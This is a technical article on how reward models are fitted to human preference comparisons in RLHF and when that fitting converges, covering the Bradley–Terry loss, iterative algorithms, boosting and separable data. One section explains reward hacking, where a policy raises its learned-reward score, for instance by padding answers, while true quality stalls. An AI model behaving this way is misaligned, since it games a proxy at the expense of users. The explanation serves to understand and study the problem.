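# Convergence of reward-model fitting from human preference data

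## What is fitted, and what does convergence mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as answering questions helpfully. People compare a limited number of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is a function r(x, y), usually a neural network, that scores answer y for prompt x. Developers then train the original model, usually called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

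If the fitting never settles, or settles on the wrong scores, the policy trains towards the wrong target. Convergence therefore matters, but the word can mean at least four different things here, and readers can easily mistake a proof about one for a proof about another.

### From comparisons to a policy

For a language model, the process usually starts after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers written by people. Developers then sample two answers to the same prompt and ask someone which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The prompt, the two answers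 and the annotator's choice, called the label, make up one preference pair. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. In the recipe that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes as standard, they use only the number at the last token of the answer and discard the earlier ones. The labels come from people, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or both. Once the reward model is trained, it scores new answers from the policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

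*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this pipeline and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Earlier researchers had fitted rewards to comparisons, but mostly in small problems with hand-coded features. In the 2017 system, while the policy acted and learned from the current reward estimate, raters compared one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was continually refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward function. With another 900, one robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function was available.

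### The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient

A comparison yields only a choice, so fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strengths in tournaments, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The model assumes that people prefer the first answer with probability

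σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The loss follows from maximum likelihood, that is, from choosing the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), the label has probability σ(Δ). For independent comparisons the probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes the Bradley–Terry loss

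L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of rewards with the lowest total loss on the data, where such rewards exist.

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule,

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ))∇Δ, where ∇Δ = ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻).

A descent step therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The increase is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the reward model gave to the rejected answer being preferred.

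Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.7. The gap Δ is 0.5, the predicted probability of the observed label is 0.62, the loss is 0.47 and the weight 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.38. If the two scores were independent parameters, one gradient step of size 1 would move them to about 1.58 and 0.32. The gap would grow to 1.26 and the loss would fall to 0.25. In a neural network, both scores depend on the same parameters, so they cannot be adjusted independently, and a step on one pair also changes the scores of other answers.

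A pair's weight depends on the gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the rejected answer's lead grows, reaching 0.88 at a gap of −2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore slightly wrong to say that the weight is largest for pairs whose answers have similar scores. It is right that the weight fades as the reward model becomes confident in the label, falling to 0.05 at a gap of 3. Because the weight never reaches zero, a single pair has no finite best gap. Whether a whole dataset has one depends on how consistent its labels are with one another.

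The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions. It requires a single ordering of the answers, which some preferences don't have. Fang and colleagues note that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The standard version also assumes that all annotators share one reward function. Finally, the model implies that mistakes vanish when one answer is far better, but people still make them. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap.

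### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends on scores only through gaps. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x does not change the gap between any two of those answers, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Same-prompt comparisons therefore cannot determine c(x), however many are collected. A raw score of 4 does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense, or that it is better than an answer to a different prompt that scored 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the data do provide information about the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles every gap and changes the predicted probabilities.

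This freedom is mostly harmless, but it can cause trouble when someone combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if each model has a different c(x), the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. The paper removes the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Christiano and colleagues instead rescaled the rewards to have mean zero and a constant spread.

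### What the policy does with the reward

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward could drift far from the answers on which people gave feedback. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

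π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why, we call this solution π_ideal and take the logarithm of both sides, which gives r(x, y) = β·log(π_ideal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ideal). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective reaches its maximum only at π = π_ideal. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

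The ideal policy shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. If the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and the reward gap between them is 0.5, then β = 5 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 52%, β = 0.5 raises it to 73%, and β = 0.1 raises it to more than 99%. The policy approaches the reference as β grows and concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as β shrinks. Nobody computes the formula directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approach the solution by sampling answers and updating the policy in small steps.

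Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the ideal policy. They then solve the formula for the reward, which lets them train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The proof concerns exact solutions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, in a token-by-token version, shifts of this kind can still affect learning from finite data by making the policy more or less likely to produce unfamiliar outputs.

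### Reward hacking

The formula for the ideal policy uses r(x, y) for every answer the reference policy could give, but the data cover only the answers that someone compared. For all other answers, the reward model extrapolates. The true reward is the reward that people's choices are assumed to express. Reward hacking, which many papers call overoptimisation, occurs when the policy's score on the learned reward rises while its true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter definition, under which optimising the learned reward must lower the expected true reward. The looser definition also includes a policy whose true reward has stopped improving and whose score now rises only because of the reward model's errors.

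In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then pads its answers, which raises the score but makes them less useful. Such a reward model can still predict the labels in its data very well. Liu and colleagues explain that this accuracy doesn't prevent the problem, because training the policy amounts to a search for high scores, and the search can concentrate on the answers that the reward model overrates. A small average error on the compared answers does not limit the error on the overrated ones.

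Convergence is hard to measure because nobody observes the true reward directly. In simulations, researchers replace it with a large "gold" reward model, which labels the pairs used to train a smaller reward model and later scores the policy.

### Two senses of stagewise fitting

"Stagewise" fitting has two unrelated meanings here. In statistics, it means building a model by adding components one at a time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models, aiming for a small group whose votes match the split among annotators. The method fits one model, computes the remaining error on each pair, fits the next model to that error while keeping the earlier ones fixed, and then adjusts the weights of all the votes. Say 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A first reward model that votes for A overshoots by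 0.3, which pushes the next one towards voting for B. If it does, voting weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce the split.

"Stagewise" can also mean that developers finish the reward model, freeze it, train the policy on it, and perhaps then collect new comparisons and start again. The 2017 system was not stagewise in this sense, since all its parts ran at once. Bilevel methods aren't either, because they treat reward fitting and policy training as one nested problem, in which the policy produces the answers that people give feedback on next.

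### Four meanings of convergence

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time for a single prompt. The true reward gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a sample of ten comparisons, A happens to win eight.

1. The optimiser converges when its loss or its parameters stop changing. On the ten comparisons, gradient descent takes the gap to log(8/2), about 1.39, and stays there.
2. The estimate converges when the fitted rewards approach the true reward as the data grow. With thousands of comparisons instead of ten, A's share of wins comes close to 70% and the fitted gap comes close to 0.85.
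3. The repeated cycle converges when another round of feedback, refitting and policy training changes nothing that matters. After the fifth round, say, the policy gives much the same answers as after the fourth, and the new comparisons leave the reward model where it was.
4. The policy's true performance converges when its true reward levels off. People shown answers from successive versions of the policy would then find the later ones no better and no worse than the earlier ones.

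Each of these can hold while another fails. The optimiser that stopped at 1.39 has converged, and further steps will not bring it to 0.85. Only more comparisons can bring the estimate closer. In the standard large-sample theory that Liu and colleagues review, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. An optimiser can also be closer to the truth before it converges than after. In this example, gradient descent starting from a gap of zero passes 0.85 on its way to 1.39.

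A wrong reward estimate can still produce the right policy. If every fitted reward is twice the true one, doubling β gives the same ideal policy as the true reward with the original β. Conversely, an estimate can become very accurate on the kinds of answers people compared while the policy shifts to other kinds and earns less true reward.

The cycle can settle with the policy's true reward levelled off at a low value, for instance when the policy no longer produces answers whose comparison would expose the reward model's mistake. The true reward can also stay flat while the cycle never settles, as when the policy alternates between two equally good styles and the reward model shifts a little with each new batch of labels.

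## When does the fit have a single best answer that an algorithm reaches?

The optimiser's convergence is the easiest of the four kinds to settle, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex for simple reward models. A convex loss never curves downwards, so every stationary point is a best fit. However, the loss may keep falling without ever reaching a minimum, or many different rewards may fit equally well.

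The smallest useful case has one prompt and two answers. Suppose people compare A with B ten times and prefer A seven times. With Δ = r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

L(Δ) = −0.7·log σ(Δ) − 0.3·log σ(−Δ),

and its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.7. The slope is zero only where the predicted share of wins equals the observed one, at Δ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847. The second derivative, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is positive everywhere, so there is no other minimum.

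Gradient descent with steps of size 1 on the gap replaces Δ by Δ + 0.7 − σ(Δ). Starting from zero, the gap moves to 0.20, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.55. Near the minimum, the slope is about 0.21 times the remaining error, because the second derivative there is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each step therefore leaves about 79% of the error, and ten steps add roughly one correct decimal digit. Shrinking the error by a roughly constant factor per step is called linear convergence, and the convergence factor here is 0.79. Longer steps converge faster in this example. With steps of size 4, the first three values are 0.800, 0.840 and 0.846.

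Lopsided results slow the descent. If A had won 99 of 100 comparisons, the best gap would be 4.60 and the second derivative there only 0.0099. The descent would then need about 230 steps of size 1 to gain one more correct digit.

### One free score per item

In a larger collection, each item can have its own free score. The items can be answers to one prompt, chess players or whole language models on a leaderboard. Ford proved in 1957 when a finite estimate of the scores exists. Butler and Whelan (2000) restate his condition in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. However the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. This is equivalent to requiring the graph of wins to be strongly connected. The graph has an arrow from one item to another if the first has beaten the second at least once, and it is strongly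 connected if the arrows lead from any item to any other, possibly through several items in between. When the condition holds, the estimate is also unique, except that the same constant can be added to all the scores.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group never lost to the rest. Raising all its scores by the same amount preserves the gaps within each group and shifts every gap between the groups in the direction of the labels, so the loss keeps falling however far the scores rise. If the two groups were never compared, the loss does not change, and infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well.

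The condition is also sufficient. In a strongly connected graph, as the scores move apart in any pattern, some loser ends up scored far above an item that beat it, and the loss on that comparison grows without limit. The minimum therefore lies at finite scores, and it is unique because the loss curves upwards in every score gap.

Three items are enough to show the condition holding and failing:

| Results | Strongly connected? | Best gap, A over B | Best gap, B over C |
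|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A beats B 7–3, B beats C 10–0 | No | 0.85 | None: grows forever |
| As in the row above, and C beats A once | Yes | 0.43 | 2.27 |

In the first row, A and C were never compared, but the fit predicts that A would beat C with probability 0.84. In the second row, C has no wins, so the split into {A, B} and {C} violates the condition. Only C's score diverges, and the gap between A and B doesn't change. Butler and Whelan show that, in general, if arrows lead both ways between two items, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only one way, it is exactly 1, and if they lead neither way, the data don't determine it.

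The third row adds one comparison, and the condition holds again. The fit is easy to check because, at the minimum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. C has a 9.4% chance in each of its ten comparisons with B and a 6.3% chance in its one comparison with A, which adds up to its one win. That single upset also halves the gap between A and B, even though people had already compared those two ten times, so strong connectivity guarantees that an answer exists but not that it is stable.

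### Zermelo's iteration

Zermelo's 1929 paper also contains an algorithm for finding the estimate. It works with strengths sᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so that item i beats item j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ for the number of times they met, and Wᵢ for the total number of wins of i. The log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σᵢ Wᵢ log sᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ log(sᵢ + sⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. Setting its derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero and solving for the sᵢ that stands alone gives the update

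sᵢ ← Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)].

The right-hand side uses the current strengths, and one repeats the update until nothing moves.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since many rearrangements of an equation give iterations that diverge. The reason it does is that a logarithm never lies above its tangent. Replace each log(sᵢ + sⱼ) in ℓ by its tangent at the current strengths. The result is a lower bound on ℓ that touches it at the current point. The bound also falls apart into separate terms, one for each item:

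Wᵢ log sᵢ′ − sᵢ′·Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)] + constant.

Zermelo's update sets sᵢ′ to the value that maximises this term. The bound is therefore at least as high at the new strengths as at the old ones, where it equals the likelihood. Since the likelihood is never below the bound, the new likelihood is at least as high as the old one. The likelihood rises at every pass until the strengths reach a stationary point, which is unique if the graph is strongly connected.

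On the two-answer example, the method finishes in one step. Starting from strengths of 1 and 1, it moves A to 7/(10/2) = 1.4 and B to 3/(10/2) = 0.6, which gives the correct ratio of 7/3. On larger problems it can be very slow.

### Newman's faster family, and where it breaks

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a much faster method by grouping the terms of the same equation differently:

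sᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ sⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)].

Zermelo's numerator counts only how many wins an item has. Here a win over a strong opponent adds nearly 1 to the numerator and a win over a weak one adds little, so information about the quality of the opposition enters sooner. Both methods belong to a family with a parameter α ≥ 0:

sᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ(α sᵢ + sⱼ)/(sᵢ + sⱼ)] / Σⱼ [(α wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)/(sᵢ + sⱼ)].

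Setting α = 1 gives Zermelo's iteration and α = 0 gives the new one. Newman proves that the likelihood rises at each update for every α in the family, provided that each update changes one item's strength and uses the latest strengths of all the others.

The α = 0 version is much faster than Zermelo's iteration. Newman simulated 1,000 players and 50,000 games and counted the passes each method needed to bring every player's chance of beating an average opponent within one millionth of its final value. Zermelo's iteration took about 1,270 passes and the α = 0 version took 12. On 247,531 human judgements of which of two photographed people looked older, Zermelo's iteration took 911 passes and the α = 0 version took 22. The smallest gain among the data sets without ties was on American football plays, where the number of passes fell from 49 to 15.

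Updating all the strengths simultaneously is safe for Zermelo's iteration, because the tangent argument covers all items at once, but it can prevent convergence when α < 1. Take the two-answer example with α = 0. The simultaneous update sets A's strength to 7/3 of B's old strength and B's to 3/7 of A's old strength. Starting from 1 and 1, the strengths move to 7/3 and 3/7, which gives a gap of 1.69, twice the correct value. The next pass returns them to 1 and 1, so the gap keeps alternating between 0 and 1.69. Updating one strength at a time avoids this problem. A moves to 7/3, B's update then leaves it at 1, and the fit is exact after one pass.

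Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, compute the convergence factor near the solution, where a value below 1 means the method converges. When items are updated in turn, the factor is below 1 for every α ≥ 0 whenever the graph of wins is strongly connected. With simultaneous updates and α < 1, it can reach or exceed 1. In a bipartite graph, the items form two groups and are compared only across groups, as with two answers to a prompt. The factor at α = 0 is then exactly 1 if the win rates match the Bradley–Terry model. In another test, Han, Lu and Xu arranged 20 items in a circle, compared only neighbours and let each item always beat the next. The graph is strongly connected, so a finite estimate exists, but the simultaneous method diverges as α approaches zero.

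Their simulations with 500 items show how much depends on who meets whom:

| Comparisons | α = 1, simultaneous | α = 1, in turn | α = 0, simultaneous | α = 0, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Mostly within two clusters | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Mostly between two groups | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

A factor of 0.128 adds nearly one correct digit per pass, while 0.838 takes 13 passes per digit. In the last row, α = 0 gives almost no advantage unless the items are updated in turn. Han and colleagues prove that α = 0 is the best choice, but only for a bipartite graph where win rates exactly match the model's predictions and one side is updated entirely before the other. Outside that setting, the evidence for α = 0 is experimental.

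Zermelo's method and plain gradient descent both converge linearly, at rates that agree up to constant factors, according to a 2023 result by Vojnović and co-authors that Fang and colleagues report. The speed of gradient descent depends on how evenly the loss curves in different directions. When few comparisons link two clusters, shifting one whole cluster against the other barely changes the loss, so gradient descent is slow to find the right distance between them. This matches the slow convergence in the middle row of the table.

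### Rewards linear in fixed features

These methods suit leaderboards, where a few items are compared many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites the public Chatbot Arena, with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward-model data, by contrast, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels. The graph of wins then consists of disconnected pairs, each with a winner that never lost. If each answer has its own free score, no finite estimate exists for any prompt.

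Disconnected prompts no longer matter when answers share parameters, because a comparison on one prompt then gives information about parameters that every other prompt uses. In the simplest version, a fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y). A language model is a reward model of this kind if its weights stay frozen and only a new final layer is trained. The gap for a pair is ω·d, where d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). Fitting ω is ordinary logistic regression on the differences d, and the loss is still convex.

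The existence condition is the same in substance. A finite best ω exists exactly when no choice of weights scores every preferred response at least as high as the rejected one and at least one preferred response strictly higher. It is unique if the feature differences d between the paired responses span the feature space. If the two responses in every pair have equal length, for example, the data cannot determine the weight on length.

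Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, avoid the existence problem by restricting the weights to a closed ball, ‖ω‖ ≤ F, on which a continuous loss always has a minimum. Features have length at most 1. Their algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes a gradient step and, if the weights have left the ball, moves them back to its surface. They state that with n comparisons and step size 1/exp(2F), the mean squared error in the fitted gaps, relative to the best fit in the ball, is at most of order (1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t steps, which is again linear convergence.

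Their proof has a gap, though. It relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant times the difference between the loss and its minimum. To establish this condition, one lemma bounds the gradient norm away from zero over the whole ball. That bound fails when the best fit lies inside the ball, because the gradient is zero at the best fit.

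A linear rate follows anyway from the curvature of the loss, and this route also shows more clearly what F does. The loss on one pair has second derivative

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) = 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)).

Since ‖ω‖ ≤ F and ‖d‖ ≤ 2, no gap can exceed 2F in size. The second derivative is therefore never below

S = 1/(2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)).

Let λ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average of ddᵀ, which measures how well the comparisons cover their least-covered direction. If the algorithm starts from zero weights and takes steps of size 1, standard theory for curved losses guarantees that each step multiplies the squared distance to the best weights by at most 1 − Sλ. The number of comparisons does not appear in this factor, so more data need not slow the fit.

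The guaranteed number of steps grows roughly like e^(2F), because S falls from 0.105 at F = 1 to 0.0025 at F = 3 and 0.000045 at F = 5. This is the slowdown from the 99-out-of-100 example, applied to the largest gap the ball allows. Actual training is usually faster, because few pairs come near that gap. The theorem's step size, about 1/400 at F = 3, is smaller than necessary. The second derivative with respect to the gap never exceeds 1/4 and ‖d‖² never exceeds 4, so steps of size 1 are safe for any F.

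The same constant S appears in Nika and colleagues' bound on how much true reward the final policy loses. The sampling error in that bound is proportional to 1/S, so if S is ten times smaller, keeping the error the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Choosing a small F avoids this, but if the best unrestricted weights lie outside the ball, the algorithm stops on the ball's surface, and the size of the fitted rewards then depends on F as well as the labels.

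All of this holds only if the features stay fixed. When training also changes the network that produces them, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters.

### Adding components one at a time

One can also fit the reward model stagewise, adding one component at a time, instead of fixing the features in advance. The classic method for comparisons is RankBoost, which Freund, Iyer, Schapire and Singer published in 2003 in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*. Its components are weak rankers, crude scoring rules that need to be only slightly better than chance. A weak ranker h might give 1 to answers that cite a source and 0 to all others. The final reward is a weighted sum, a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, and each coefficient stays fixed once its component is added.

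RankBoost uses the exponential loss e^(−Δ) in place of the Bradley–Terry loss. Every pair starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. Find a weak ranker with scores between 0 and 1, and compute its edge q, the weighted average of h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). For a ranker that gives only 0 or 1, the edge is the weight of the pairs it orders correctly minus the weight of those it orders wrongly, and ties count for nothing.
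2. Give it the coefficient a = ½ ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)), which grows with the edge.
3. Multiply each pair's weight by exp(−a(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))), so that wrongly ordered pairs gain weight. Then divide all the weights by their sum Z, so that they add up to 1 again.

The guarantee concerns the training ranking error, the share of pairs whose preferred answer does not score higher than the rejected one. For each such pair Δ ≤ 0, so e^(−Δ) is at least 1, and the average exponential loss is at least as large as the error. Unrolling the weight updates shows that this average equals the product of all the Z's. For the coefficient above, each Z is at most √(1 − q²). After T rounds, therefore,

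training ranking error ≤ Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_T ≤ √(1 − q₁²)·√(1 − q₂²)·…·√(1 − q_T²).

The bound requires each weak ranker's edge to stay away from zero on the current weights, which emphasise the pairs that earlier rankers got wrong. An edge of 0.2 corresponds to ordering 60% of the weight correctly if there are no ties. If every round has this edge, the bound falls by 2% per round and drops below 1% after 226 rounds. A consistently negative edge also works, because the coefficient then becomes negative and reverses the ranker.

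With contradictory labels, this cannot continue indefinitely. In the 7-of-10 example, a ranker that gives A 1 and B 0 has an edge of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a coefficient of ½ ln(7/3) ≈ 0.424. After reweighting, the seven labels for A together carry half the weight and the three for B carry the other half, so every possible ranker has an edge of zero and the fit stops. The bound stays at 0.917, although the actual error is 0.3.

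The exponential loss, 0.7e^(−Δ) + 0.3e^Δ, is smallest where e^(2Δ) = 7/3, so the fitted gap, 0.424, is half the Bradley–Terry gap. The answers are still ranked correctly, but halving the gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling the KL coefficient β. The exponential loss also penalizes outliers more heavily. At a gap of −3 its gradient has size 20, compared with 0.95 for the Bradley–Terry loss, so most of the later components may be fitted to a few wrong labels.

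Researchers have used boosted trees as reward models, but not with RankBoost's loss. Sun and colleagues trained LightGBM, a program that adds small decision trees one after another, on numerical representations of prompts and answers taken from language models. They labelled each answer "won" or "lost" and trained on the answers separately rather than in pairs, using the classifier's log-odds of winning as the reward. RankBoost's product bound therefore does not apply to these models. To test them, Sun and colleagues drew 500 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest score and graded it with a gold reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. The classifiers, both trees and neural networks, generally improved the gold score more than a neural network trained on the Bradley–Terry loss, but the Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were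 wrong.

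## What happens when the data have no finite best fit?

Most of the convergence rates above assume that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but for language models it usually doesn't. If each answer has its own free score and appears in only one comparison, no finite scores minimize the loss. Sharing parameters across answers can produce a finite minimum only if the reward model cannot fit all the labels at once.

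A large network can usually fit every preference label in its training data. Even with frozen features, a final layer of m weights can fit any m labels if the feature differences between the paired answers are linearly independent. A final layer of 4,096 weights could then fit 4,096 labels assigned by coin toss, and training usually adjusts the earlier layers too. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) cites experiments in which image classifiers easily fitted random labels.

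Data are separable for a reward model if some setting of its parameters scores every preferred answer above its rejected partner. Doubling the final layer's weights then doubles every score gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite setting can be the best. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the data are not separable, because no reward model can match both labels, and the gap for that pair stays finite. A dataset with one label per pair contains no such disagreements to prevent separability.

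### A gap that never stops growing

Suppose people compare A with B ten times and prefer A every time. The average loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which falls towards zero as Δ grows but never reaches it. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the gap grows at the rate

dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + e^Δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from a gap of zero gives

e^Δ + Δ = t + 1,

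so for large t the gap is close to log t.

| Training time t | Gap Δ | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The reward does not converge, even though the loss does. At t = 1,000, the loss can fall by only another 0.001, so someone watching it would probably stop paying attention. But the reward gap grows by a third between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000.

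Ten wins out of ten are weak evidence for a gap of this size. If people prefer A 80% of the time, the true gap is 1.39, and A wins all ten comparisons in about 11% of samples. The fitted gap passes 1.39 at t ≈ 4.4 and stays above it. The loss would have a finite minimum only if new comparisons were added and A lost some of them.

### What does converge for linear models

The weights of a linear reward model grow without limit, but their direction converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this and shows that the limit is the direction with the largest margin, which is the smallest gap among the training pairs when the weights are scaled to length 1. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest weight vector ŵ that gives every pair a gap of at least 1.

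The theorem assumes fixed features, separable data, a sufficiently small constant step size and a loss that decays exponentially for large gaps. The Bradley–Terry loss qualifies, because it is close to e^(−Δ) when Δ is large. The starting point can be anything. After t steps the weights are

ω(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows at most like log log t.

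A pair's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its gap grows. Other things being equal, a pair with a gap of 10 has about 150 times the effect of a pair with a gap of 15. Late in training, almost all of the change in the weights therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, and the weights end up pointing in the direction of a weighted sum of those pairs' feature differences.

This limit does not depend on how often each comparison occurs. For example, a reward model might have two features, accuracy and length. In 1,000 pairs, the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and equally long. In one further pair, it is two units longer and equally accurate. The smallest weights that score the preferred answer at least 1 higher in every pair are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for length, a ratio of 2. The ratio would be the same with one pair of each kind.

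The weights approach their limiting direction very slowly. Under gradient flow on the total loss, the ratio of the two weights is 3.9 at t = 100, 3.0 at t = 10,000 and 2.6 at t = 100 million. In general, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the loss shrinks like 1/t. A real training run would stop long before the weights got close to the limit, so the theorem is a better guide to the trend in their ratio than to its value when training stops.

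If the limiting direction misorders even one held-out pair, the growing scale makes the loss on that pair increase like log t. Soudry and colleagues show the same pattern in an image classifier trained without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They recommend using the error rate rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop. That is reasonable for a classifier, which uses only the sign of its output, but less so for a reward model, because a policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the reward gaps.

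The limit depends on the optimiser too. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum did not change it, but Adam, which is used to train most language models, produced weights that pointed in a different direction. Boosting, which adds one component at a time, also converges to a different limit. Under the exponential loss and with small enough steps, it maximises a margin that measures the weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their length.

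### What does converge for neural networks

Lyu and Li extend the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. If the score has this property, so does the gap between two scores.

The other main assumption is that the total training loss at some point falls below a threshold, which is ln 2 for the Bradley–Terry loss. The model must then rank every pair correctly, because a single misordered pair adds at least ln 2 to the loss. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the L-th power of the parameters' length, never decreases. The loss tends to zero and the parameters grow without limit. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, because the version for finite steps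 requires a smooth network.

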